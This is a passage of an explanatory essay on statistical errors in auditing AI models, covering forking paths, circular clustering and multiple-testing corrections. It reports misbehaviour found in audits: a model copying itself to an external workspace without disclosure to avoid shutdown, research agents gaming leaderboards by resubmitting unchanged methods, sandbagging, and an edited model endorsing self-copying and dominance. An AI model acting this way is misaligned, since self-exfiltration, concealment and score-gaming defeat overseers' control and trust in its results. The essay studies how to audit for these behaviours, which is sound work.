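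The rule for excluding audits in which a model never reached the decision point matters for Beam's most worrying result. In one scenario, Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an external workspace so that the copy could finish, and it didn't disclose this. Several comparison models scored zero on that scenario, but Reflection found that they had never considered copying themselves, because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. If those models count as having reached the decision point, they are well-behaved baselines that make Beam look bad. Otherwise, the auditor should drop those audits and has much less to compare Beam with. Both readings seem defensible, and an auditor who has already seen the grades knows which one favours Beam.

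The size of the result also depends on which audits the auditor counts. Reflection gives Beam a rate of 0.3 for running without authorisation, all from this one scenario out of three. If the three scenarios kept similar numbers of audits, Beam ran without authorisation in about 90% of audits of that scenario, 30% of audits of that behaviour and 6% of all audits.

Elsewhere in the same report, Reflection shows how data can safely guide a choice. It measured how well a monitor can detect behaviours such as sandbagging (deliberately answering badly to hide an ability), using only problems where a change to the prompt brought out the behaviour. For each problem it collected 30 responses with the change and 30 without. It used 18 from each set to decide whether to keep the problem and the other 12 to score the monitor. In Gelman and Loken's notation this is *T*(*y*₂; φ(*y*₁)), where the choice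 depends only on data that the test doesn't use. Reflection then also dropped problems where the 12 scoring responses showed no effect or a negative one, which reintroduces a little selection based on the test data.

### When agents do the searching

Agents can explore far more of these paths than people can. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave coding agents four research questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and a dataset for each. Each agent tried 100 analyses, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report. This took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Every agent had instructions to be rigorous, but also a short paragraph stating a prior belief.

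Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing conclusions about immigration, even on a version of the data in which Miao and colleagues had randomly broken any link between immigration and attitudes. The first round of analyses gave nearly the same results regardless of the agents' beliefs. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, so checking the final reports would not have exposed the problem. A seed instruction that states a suspicion could plausibly steer an investigator agent in the same way.

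Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief alone. In nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible in the prompt made only a modest difference. Openly encouraging agents to look for support mattered much more. Agents given that instruction supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues made every agent produce 100 analyses before choosing one, which gave it more chances to find one that fit its belief.

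The advantage of agents is that an auditor can log every step they take. In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study of agents that search for ways to train misbehaviour out of models. A monitor read the full record of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and caught cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method the researchers reported.

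An investigator agent could do the same thing by repeating an unchanged audit until the judge flags something. If each run has a 5% chance of a false finding, five runs have a 23% chance of at least one. A log makes this easy to spot if someone reads it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also made each agent describe its method in a document that the system froze before there were any results, so the agent couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. They caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They acknowledge that the winner's curse inflates the score of the best of roughly 150 methods, even when the search is honest.

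A monitor that looks for cheating will probably miss forking paths, because each step looks reasonable. A log also records only the path the agent took, while Gelman and Loken's argument concerns the paths it would have taken on other data. As Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, nobody can find out which paths a human researcher would have taken. But an auditor can restart an agent with the same instructions and different data, as Miao and colleagues did with their scrambled dataset.

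### Running every defensible version

An auditor can run a multiverse analysis, which means following every reasonable analysis path and reporting the spread of results instead of defending one path. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed a study of how fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes, using between 120 and 210 versions of the analysis. To decide which versions were reasonable, they looked at choices the original researchers had made in other publications.

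Once an audit has its transcripts and grades, changing the cut-off or the exclusions takes almost no work. Changing the judge takes more, because the transcripts have to be graded again, and new seeds require new conversations. Readers should know if a finding appears at a cut-off of 7 but disappears at 6.

A multiverse analysis doesn't provide an error rate. Suppose an auditor runs 128 versions at the 0.05 level and there is nothing to find. If the versions were independent, about six would be significant in a typical audit. If they were near-copies, usually none would be, but in one audit out of 20 nearly all of them would be. So even 128 significant results out of 128 could be a one-in-20 accident. To judge how surprising a result is, the auditor needs to know how correlated the versions' results are when no pattern exists. The auditor can estimate this by shuffling the labels and repeating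 the whole analysis. Rohrer and colleagues also warn against reading the share of versions that agree as the probability that the finding is true.

People also disagree about which versions of an analysis to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran this kind of analysis on the same three datasets about teenagers and technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other disputed some of the choices and found a substantial negative link for girls who use social media. The two teams were partly answering different questions, and an audit can also mistake different questions for versions of the same one. If tests support "favours its developer's browser" but not "favours its developer's products", the first finding isn't necessarily fragile, because the two claims are different.

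A list of versions drawn up in advance will also miss some forks. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 of their agents' analysis choices into a fixed set of categories, about a third didn't fit. Miao and colleagues avoid a fixed list by having agents generate the analyses. They then calculate an *m*-value, which estimates how often a plausible analysis would lead to a claim at least as extreme as the published one. When they applied this to a study in which human teams had analysed the same immigration data, 13.5% of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. A low *m*-value suggests that a result depends on unusual choices. A high one doesn't show that the result is correct, because all the analyses may share the same mistake, such as using a judge that mislabels ordinary politeness as flattery.

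Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative judge setups in advance and running each of them twice. Repeating only the main setup isn't enough, because the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across the eight setups. The most repeatable judges gave a verdict without any reasoning, but switching from the default judge to one of these changed at least 37% of outcomes, mostly because the new judge called many more ties.

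## Groups and clusters defined after the results are seen

An auditor with thousands of transcripts will often sort them into groups before deciding what to test. Software can turn each transcript into a list of numbers representing its content (an embedding) and group similar transcripts into clusters. Suppose the target keeps steering users towards its developer's products in one cluster. The auditor scores every transcript for favouritism, finds that this cluster scores far above the rest, and reports a tiny p-value. But the software grouped those transcripts partly because of the favouritism, so the cluster was almost guaranteed to score high.

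Random noise alone can produce this result. Suppose 100 transcripts have random scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the auditor splits them at the median. The high half will average about 0.8 and the low half about −0.8. In an ordinary t-test, this difference is about 13 standard errors, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. But the test assumes that the auditor formed the groups without looking at the scores. More transcripts make the problem worse. With 400, the difference would be about 26 standard errors.

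The same thing happens with real data. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) used software to divide 600 immune cells, all of one type, into three clusters by gene activity. Ordinary tests gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters. An auditor who got p-values this small could not fix the problem by correcting for the number of tests.

Clustering software also usually returns as many clusters as the user requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models' metaphors about time form two clusters, and reports that every clustering method tested selected more than two. A language model labelled what each of 750 responses compared time to, and the result was one dominant comparison and many rare ones.

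Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) checked all 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, but did not think that all of these papers' main claims were wrong.

One of their demonstrations shows that a test on held-out data can mislead if all the data was used to choose what to test. They used all the data to pick the points in the brain that responded differently to different conditions. They then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier could apparently tell which task a person was doing with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they picked the points without using the test data, accuracy on the task fell to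 chance. Accuracy on the type of object the person was looking at fell to about 75%, which was still significant. An auditor would make the same mistake by searching all the transcripts for prompts that bring out a bias, and only then setting half of those transcripts aside for testing.

### Held-out transcripts still need sorting

Even a split made at the start can fail for clusters, because new transcripts may be assigned to clusters using the same scores that are then tested. In the noise example, the auditor could take the dividing line from the first 100 scores, which would be close to 0, then collect 100 new transcripts and sort them into high and low groups by that line. The groups will again average about 0.8 and −0.8, and the p-value will be just as small. Gao and colleagues clustered half of a simulated set of noise, assigned the other half to clusters by its nearest neighbours,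 and found that the p-values were still far too small.

Held-out data can show whether the target's replies land in a cluster more often than a baseline model's do. To test this, the auditor fixes the sorting rule, gives both models the same new prompts and sorts the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the models behave alike, their replies should land in the cluster equally often, however strange the cluster is. Held-out data can't show that the cluster's members differ on the features that decide membership, but that question is usually less useful to an auditor looking for a hidden objective.

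### Testing the clusters themselves

Sometimes the auditor does need to know whether two clusters are really distinct, for instance whether a target has two different ways of responding to a shutdown notice. Gao and colleagues offer a test that takes the clustering into account. It measures the distance *d* between the centres of the two clusters, then imagines sliding them closer together or further apart while everything else about the data stays the same. At each distance φ it checks whether the software would still have found the same two clusters. The distances at which it would form a set *S*, and the p-value is

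*p* = P(φ ≥ *d* | φ is in *S*),

where φ follows the distribution that the distance would have if the two groups had the same true mean.

In the noise example, suppose the halves' means differ by 1.596 and the two scores on either side of the median are 0.025 apart, both typical values. Pushing the halves together by more than 0.025 would change which transcripts were in which half, so *S* contains only distances of at least 1.571. Without that restriction, a distance of 1.596 or more would be extremely unlikely, but among distances of at least 1.571 its probability is about 0.37, so it is no longer evidence of a real difference.

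For the immune cells of a single type, the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three cell types they were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the test can still detect real clusters. The test can also miss real clusters. When Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length, three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked clearly separate had p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. The observed distances were close to the lower edge of *S*, where the test has little power. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) reports that adding a little randomness to the clustering increases power.

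The test assumes normally distributed noise of known size, which is hard to justify for text. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) is closer to the auditor's problem because it tests clusters of features that a neural network computes. But its worked example needs a network built from piecewise-linear steps, and the language models that produce text embeddings generally aren't built that way.

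Data thinning, a different repair, splits each observation in two instead of dividing the observations into two sets. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) describe how to do this for several kinds of data in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*. For example, an auditor counting flattering remarks in transcripts can toss a coin for each remark to put it in pile A or pile B, which gives every transcript an A count and a B count. If the original counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the A and B counts are independent. The auditor clusters the transcripts by their A counts and compares the clusters' B counts. Every transcript already has a cluster, so the auditor doesn't have to assign new transcripts to clusters.

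For normally distributed scores, thinning adds random noise, and the auditor must know the variance σ² to add the right amount. If the auditor splits each score evenly but uses a wrong value σ̃², the two parts have a covariance of (σ² − σ̃²)/4. With a true variance of 1 and an assumed variance of 0.64, their correlation is 0.22, which in the example with 100 transcripts would raise the false-positive rate of a two-sided test from 5% to about 40%. The auditor needs the variance within clusters, which is hard to estimate before knowing what the clusters are. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) argues that in practice the method ends up assuming there are no clusters. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) offers an alternative for counts with many zeros, which would suit rare behaviours.

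A single yes-or-no result can't be thinned, but an auditor with access to the model can ask for two replies to every prompt, group the prompts by the first replies, and compare the groups using the second. Neufeld and colleagues' method for thinning the number of successes in a fixed number of tries amounts to the same thing.

The auditor shouldn't then compare each group's second replies with its first replies. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* illustrates this error with researchers who group neurons by their initial activity. On a second measurement, the least active neurons seem to become more active and the most active less so, because the extreme first readings were partly due to chance. In an audit, the model would seem to behave better on a second run of the prompts that had produced its worst behaviour, and the auditor might conclude that it had noticed the test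 and was hiding something.

### Clustering prompts instead of replies

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by clustering the prompts. Its system looks for differences between a model and a modified version of it, using three collections of prompts: 135 categories of statements about personality and values (Persona), 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia (BOLD). Software sorts the TruthfulQA prompts into 15 clusters and the BOLD prompts into 50, while the Persona prompts keep their existing categories.

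Both models answer the same prompts. Within each cluster, the system sets aside some prompts with all their replies. A language model reads about 20 replies from each model to the remaining prompts and proposes one difference between the models. A judge then sees the proposed difference and one held-out prompt with its reply, without knowing which model wrote the reply, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits each model's description. Pope and colleagues measure how well the ratings separate the models by AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random pair of replies, one from each model, in the right order (0.5 if the judge is guessing). They test whether the ratings separate the models, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%.

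This isn't circular, because the models' behaviour doesn't affect which cluster a prompt belongs to. The test also compares two models within a cluster, not one cluster with another.

To see whether the system could find a known difference, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone interested in acquiring power. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, each time searching the 35 categories of prompts about the other personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 proposed differences passed the test, and 65% of the categories produced a description that matched the persona. Every run produced at least one matching description.

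The 65% is better evidence than the perfect record. If the judge model wrongly accepted one description in 20, independently each time, 83% of runs would contain a match by chance. For a persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, only 10% of categories produced a match, and occasional judging errors could account for much of that. The gap between 34.6 and 65% also matters to auditors. About a third of the descriptions separated the two models on held-out prompts but didn't name the persona, usually naming a related, less specific trait instead.

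Pope and colleagues then studied three real modifications. The table shows how many differences passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model trained on another model's reasoning worked through questions step by step, as expected, but also refused harmful requests more consistently. The model with ten edited facts drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics and turned questions into surveys. One edit had changed the answer to a question about where someone lived to Tirana, the Albanian capital. A standard test with yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. The model made to forget Harry Potter gave vaguer and less accurate completions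 about real people and institutions.

The zero for Harry Potter on the Persona prompts is the main evidence that the system doesn't report differences that aren't there. With nothing to find, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should report something in at most about 5% of runs, so a valid test would be expected to produce three empty runs. A circular test would have reported many differences. But this modification did change the model, so comparing a model with an identical copy would be a cleaner check. The counts also depend on the judge. For the edited model, an average of 29.3 differences passed across the three collections with the main judge, 14.0 with a Gemini model and 16.7 with GPT-5-nano.

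### Choosing a subgroup afterwards

An auditor may notice a pattern only after seeing the results, for example that the target favours its developer's products mainly when students ask about software in German. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) show how to account for choosing a group this way without collecting a second round of data. They calculate a confidence bound for every possible group so that, 95% of the time, all the bounds are correct at once. The auditor can then report the bound for any group, even one chosen after seeing the results.

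To find the bounds, they randomly resample the original data, allowing repeats, and measure how far each group's result moves from its original value. They adjust these movements for group size and record the largest. After repeating this many times, they set every group's margin of error using the movement that only 5% of the samples exceeded. Results for overlapping groups tend to move together, so the margins can be smaller than a Bonferroni correction would require.

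They also apply a less strict version, which limits the expected share of flags that are false to 10%, to COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict reoffending. Using records for 6,781 people, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which the algorithm wrongly labelled people high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. Journalists had already reported such errors for Black defendants. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, regardless of race.

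The auditor must still define a limited collection of possible groups in advance. If a group could be any set of transcripts, the auditor could pick out exactly the biased ones, and no useful margin could allow for that. Groups can be defined by combinations of recorded features, such as the user's language, topic and occupation. Covering many groups also takes a lot of data. In one simulation with 400 observations, the bounds confirmed 43% of the groups that truly met a performance standard. The share rose to 74% with 1,600 observations.

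### Merging findings into one objective

Grouping after the fact is harder to notice when an auditor groups *findings*. Suppose an auditor tests 100 independent candidates, all false, and five have a p-value of 0.04. All five could be signs of a desire for influence, so the auditor combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values from independent tests. The combined p-value is about 0.0004. But 100 false candidates will produce five p-values below 0.05 on average, so this result is not unusual. Fisher's method is valid only if the auditor chose which tests to combine before seeing their results.

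Testing each finding on held-out prompts doesn't solve this, because the merged objective is a new claim. In Pope and colleagues' system, a language model reads all the differences that passed and summarizes recurring themes. They call this step "purely descriptive" and suggest testing the themes in future work. One theme for the model with ten edited facts is that it more often endorses gaining resources, copying itself and dominating others. The summary cites six findings for this theme, including one from prompts about escaping a sandbox (a restricted environment for running an AI system), where the edited model more often described sandboxing as imprisonment. This description separated the two models slightly on those prompts (AUC 0.584) but did no better than guessing on other prompts (AUC 0.492), so it is poor support for a general desire for dominance.

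The theme also leaves out most of what changed. The same model inserted advertisements, contradicted itself and digressed into Albanian politics. These changes look more like damage from the edits than a new goal. There are about 4.5 million ways to choose six findings from 41, and an auditor looking for a sinister objective needs only one set that fits together.

An auditor who suspects such an objective should write it down as a new candidate and work out what it predicts beyond the findings that suggested it. If the edited model values dominance, it should also behave differently from the original when, for example, it divides a budget between its own project and someone else's.

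## Choosing which error rate to control

An auditor with a fixed list of candidate objectives and a valid p-value for each one still has to decide how small a p-value must be before the candidate goes in the report. That depends on which mistakes the auditor wants to limit. Let *V* be the number of false findings in the report and *R* the total number of findings. The family-wise error rate is the probability of reporting even one false finding:

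FWER = P(*V* ≥ 1).

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of findings that are false instead:

FDR = E(*V*/*R*), where *V*/*R* counts as zero if there are no findings.

If every candidate is false, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, because any findings are then 100% false. Otherwise the false discovery rate is usually lower. An audit that reports 40 findings, two of them false, has made a family-wise error, but 95% of its findings are correct. The false discovery rate is an average over imagined repeats of the audit, so even when it is controlled at 5%, more than 5% of the findings in a particular report may be false.

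### Four rules and ten p-values

The Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/*m* for *m* tests controls the family-wise error rate. If *m*₀ of the candidates are false, the probability that at least one of them passes is at most *m*₀ × 0.05/*m*, which can't exceed 0.05. This bound comes from adding the false candidates' individual probabilities of passing, so it holds however the tests depend on each other.

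Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni without weakening its error guarantee. Holm's rule reports everything that Bonferroni reports and sometimes more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. When the rule reaches the first false candidate, all *m*₀ false candidates remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*m*₀. The chance that any false candidate has a p-value that small is at most 5%, again under any dependence. In Holm's example with ten tests, four effects were very large, two were moderate and four were zero. Bonferroni detected both moderate effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's rule did so with probability 0.565.

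The Benjamini–Hochberg rule finds the largest rank *k* at which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and reports the *k* candidates with the smallest p-values. A p-value threshold *t* lets through at most about *mt* false candidates, so if *k* candidates pass, the false share is at most about *mt*/*k*. Requiring this bound to be at most 0.05 gives the rule.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their rule works for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended the proof to a form of positive dependence, in which a high score on one false candidate tends to go with high scores on the others. The extended proof covers many one-sided comparisons with a single control, such as an audit that compares replies under several conditions with the same baseline. It may not cover candidates that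 compete. A reply that recommends one browser usually doesn't recommend another, so a high score for one lowers the other's score.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction allows for any kind of dependence among the tests by dividing the 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. That sum is 2.93 for ten tests and 5.88 for 200.

The table applies the four rules to ten p-values. The last four (0.21, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90) fail under every rule.

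| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
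| **Findings** | | **2** | **2** | **5** | **1** |

Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and reports that result along with all those with smaller p-values, while Holm starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first that fails. If the third p-value had been 0.016, just above its threshold of 0.015, Benjamini–Hochberg would still have reported it because the fifth passes.

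Benjamini–Yekutieli controls a less strict error rate than Bonferroni but can report fewer findings, because its threshold is higher than Bonferroni's only from the third rank with ten tests, or from the sixth with 200. Like Benjamini–Yekutieli, Bonferroni works under any dependence, and any rule that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the false discovery rate. An auditor who expects one or two real findings and worries about dependence should therefore use Holm's rule. The worry may be exaggerated, though. With ten tests, the worst-case dependence would raise Benjamini–Hochberg's error rate from 5% to about 15%, but Benjamini and Yekutieli call this case bizarre and rarely seen in practice.

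### Matching the rate to the decision

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend family-wise control when a conclusion is likely to be wrong if any one of the findings behind it is wrong. This applies to a decision to block a release because a model sabotages safety research, if the decision rests on a single finding. It also applies to a public accusation that a developer trained its model to favour its own products. If the finding behind the accusation is a false positive, the report's other correct findings don't make the accusation fair.

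An auditor who is only making a shortlist, and will test each candidate on new prompts, can accept a false discovery rate of 10% or 20%. Benjamini and Hochberg compare this kind of search to screening chemicals for possible drugs, where researchers want as many leads as possible but not so many false ones that they overwhelm the second round of testing.

The number of findings behind a conclusion matters more than how serious it sounds. If 30 separate tests suggest that a model favours its developer, a few false positives probably don't change the conclusion, and controlling the false discovery rate may be enough. But the auditor can then accuse the developer only of the general pattern, and can't single out the most embarrassing of the 30 findings.

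### What counts as the family

All four rules need *m*, and the auditor has some freedom in choosing it. Suppose the ten p-values in the table come from one of four models in a release, the developer makes 12 such releases a year, and every model gets the same ten tests. The next table shows how many findings the auditor would report for that model.

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg, other models' p-values all large | Benjamini–Hochberg, same ten p-values for every model |
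|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| One release | 40 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| One year | 480 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Bonferroni becomes stricter as the family grows. Benjamini–Hochberg becomes stricter only if the added tests contain few findings.

Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the false discovery rate separately in several families also controls it overall, provided that the families are large and don't consist only of false candidates. The second condition could easily fail in audits, because many models may have no hidden objective. If an auditor applies Benjamini–Hochberg separately to 100 such models, about five audits will report a finding, and all the findings across the 100 audits will be false.

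Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, show how hard the choice can be, using a cancer drug trial that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for a measure of how well patients function day to day, and the Bonferroni correction raises this to 0.07. Suppose another research group works only on that measure and asks for only those data. It seems reasonable for that group to run one test and report a significant result, although the data are the same. But if the original team contacted the group because the result looked good, the correction should apply. Pawitan and Sjölander conclude that a test can legitimately belong to several families of tests.

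In an audit, the family should contain every test that could have led to the same decision. If a finding on any of the four models would delay the release, the family is the 40 tests. If a regulator looks at a year of audits and names the worst model, the family is all 480. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that a family contains every test that was a candidate for emphasis. The auditor should fix the family before seeing results, because both sides have an incentive to adjust it. A developer could ask for 190 implausible candidates to be tested alongside the original ten, which would lower the Bonferroni threshold from 0.005 to 0.00025 and leave neither finding significant.

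False discovery control has the opposite weakness, because adding easy true findings loosens it. Suppose an auditor compares a retrained model with the original on ten alarming candidates, and adds 20 differences certain to show up, such as longer replies and more bullet points. The 20 easy findings take the first 20 ranks, so the smallest p-value among the alarming candidates is compared with 21 × 0.05/30 = 0.035 instead of 0.005. If all ten alarming candidates are false, the audit will still report at least one of them about 30% of the time. The false discovery rate is only 1.7%, because any false finding appears in a list with 20 true ones, but readers of the report will care mainly about the alarming findings.

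This can happen without any intent to mislead. In one of Pope and colleagues' comparisons between a model and a modified version, an average of 108 out of 135 differences passed. If those 135 tests formed one family, a difference with a p-value of 0.04 could have passed.

Benjamini and Hochberg's main example has the same feature. A trial of two treatments for heart attack patients made 15 comparisons of what happened after treatment. The comparison of deaths in hospital had a p-value of 0.0095. Three findings, on allergic reactions and bleeding, are significant under Bonferroni, but the one on deaths is not. It is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the fourth-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.0133. Without the other three findings in the family, the threshold for deaths would have been 0.0042, and nothing would have been significant. It seems strange for evidence about allergic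 reactions to affect whether we conclude that a drug saves lives. An auditor can avoid this by putting the serious candidates in a separate family before the audit starts.

### Bounds for findings chosen afterwards

Auditors rarely give every finding equal attention. They may take the five findings from Benjamini–Hochberg and write about the three that seem to form a theme. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, point out that selecting findings this way can push the false discovery rate above its stated level. They reverse the procedure so that the auditor first picks any set of candidates, for any reason, and the method then calculates how many of them could be false.

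The method is closed testing. For every possible set of candidates, the auditor tests the hypothesis that none of its candidates is real. With ten candidates there are 1,023 such sets. The auditor rejects the hypothesis for a set only if the test rejects it for that set and for every larger set that contains it. The maximum number of false candidates in the auditor's chosen set is then the size of its largest subset for which the auditor did not reject the hypothesis.

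To see why this works, let *T* be the set of all false candidates. The test of *T* wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. When it doesn't reject, closed testing can't reject any subset of *T* either, because it rejects a set only if the tests of all larger sets containing it also reject. The false candidates in the auditor's chosen set form one such subset, so their number can't exceed the bound. This holds for every possible choice at once, so the auditor can look at all the bounds before choosing. As *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) notes, the auditor can change the choice as often as desired.

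The results depend on the test used for each set. Using Bonferroni for each set gives Holm's rule, as Hommel (1988) showed. The Simes test instead rejects if any p-value in the set passes its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for that set. With 95% confidence, at least two of the five Benjamini–Hochberg findings are real using Simes tests, and at least four are real using Fisher's method. If the auditor picks out the findings with p-values of 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024 because they share a theme, the lower bound on how many are real is two with Fisher's method and zero with Simes.

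Fisher's method, however, requires independent tests, and tests of candidates scored on the same replies usually aren't independent. Simes' test is valid under some forms of positive dependence, and a stricter version is valid under any dependence.

Goeman and Solari illustrate the gain with 16 possible side effects of a drug. The smallest p-value was 0.02, and none of the effects was significant under either a family-wise rule or Benjamini–Hochberg. A researcher might still notice that diarrhoea, nausea and mouth inflammation all affect the digestive tract. Closed testing with Fisher's method gives 95% confidence that at least one of the three is a real side effect, although Goeman and Solari admit that the method's assumption of independence is open to dispute.

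Closed testing also avoids the earlier mistake of pooling five findings hand-picked from 100 false candidates. If the family includes all 100, it typically won't guarantee that any of the five is real. But closed testing can't show that a theme is correct. A guarantee that at least two of three findings are real doesn't identify which two, or show that a desire for influence explains them.

The candidates also have to be on a finite list before the audit, which excludes ideas that an investigator agent comes up with along the way, although corrections based on e-values can handle a growing list. Without mathematical shortcuts, the number of sets becomes unmanageable beyond 20 to 30 candidates.

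### How many findings are false

A 5% threshold doesn't mean that 5% of findings are false. Suppose one candidate in 100 is real, and the audit has an 80% chance of detecting it (the audit's power). On average the audit reports 0.8 true findings and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 false ones, so

share of findings that are false = 4.95/(4.95 + 0.8) ≈ 86%.

The share would fall to 36% if ten of the 100 candidates were real, and rise to 98% if only one in 1,000 were. Nobody knows the base rate for hidden objectives, and it probably depends on who writes the candidates. A list based on what developers have incentives to train should have a higher base rate than one that a language model produced by free association.

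Bonferroni reduces the threshold to 0.0005 and the average number of false findings to 0.05. With the same number of prompts, though, the chance of detecting the real candidate falls from 80% to 21%. Over many such audits, 19% of the findings would be false. The false discovery rate is only about 4%, because it counts an audit with no findings as zero, and three-quarters of these audits report nothing. A reader who sees only the audits that found something should therefore expect a higher share of false findings than the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling the share among audits with at least one finding, but this is impossible in general, because that share is always 100% when every candidate is false.

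### The cost in missed findings

More prompts can restore the lost power. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p*₁ of replies without a condition and *p*₂ with it, the number of prompts needed in each arm is about

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *z*_α is the number of standard errors that the threshold requires, and *z*_β is 0.84 for 80% power. The table applies this formula to a rise from 2% to 6%, with one-sided tests and a Bonferroni correction.

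| Tests | Threshold | Prompts per arm for 80% power | Power with 295 prompts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 295 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 555 | 47% |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 890 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 1,315 | 3% |

Testing 200 candidates instead of one requires about three times as many prompts per candidate. Two-sided tests would need about 375 prompts per arm for one test and 965 for 200. These numbers are approximate because the formula assumes a normal distribution and 2% of 295 replies is only about six.

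If each candidate needs its own prompts, testing 200 candidates with 890 prompts in each of two arms requires 356,000 replies, compared with 118,000 without the correction. An auditor limited to a fixed number of queries will instead miss more true effects. Madras and colleagues found that adding a correction to their AI auditors reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries.

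Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested whether 12 features of prompt edits were associated with better or worse performance on five types of task, for a total of 60 tests. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, but only two passed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. If there were no real associations, about three of the 60 would have fallen below 0.05 by chance, so some of the nine that failed the correction may well be real. Gong and Wen report the two as confirmed and the others separately as exploratory. An audit report could do the same, as long as it keeps the exploratory findings out of the headline.

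### The case against correcting

Some researchers think routine correction is a mistake. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that it reduces false positives only by increasing false negatives, and that it rests on a "universal null hypothesis" in which chance is the default explanation for everything observed. In Rothman's view, science instead assumes that nature follows regular laws, so researchers should pursue unexpected results even if some turn out to be wrong. Rothman made a similar case in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014).

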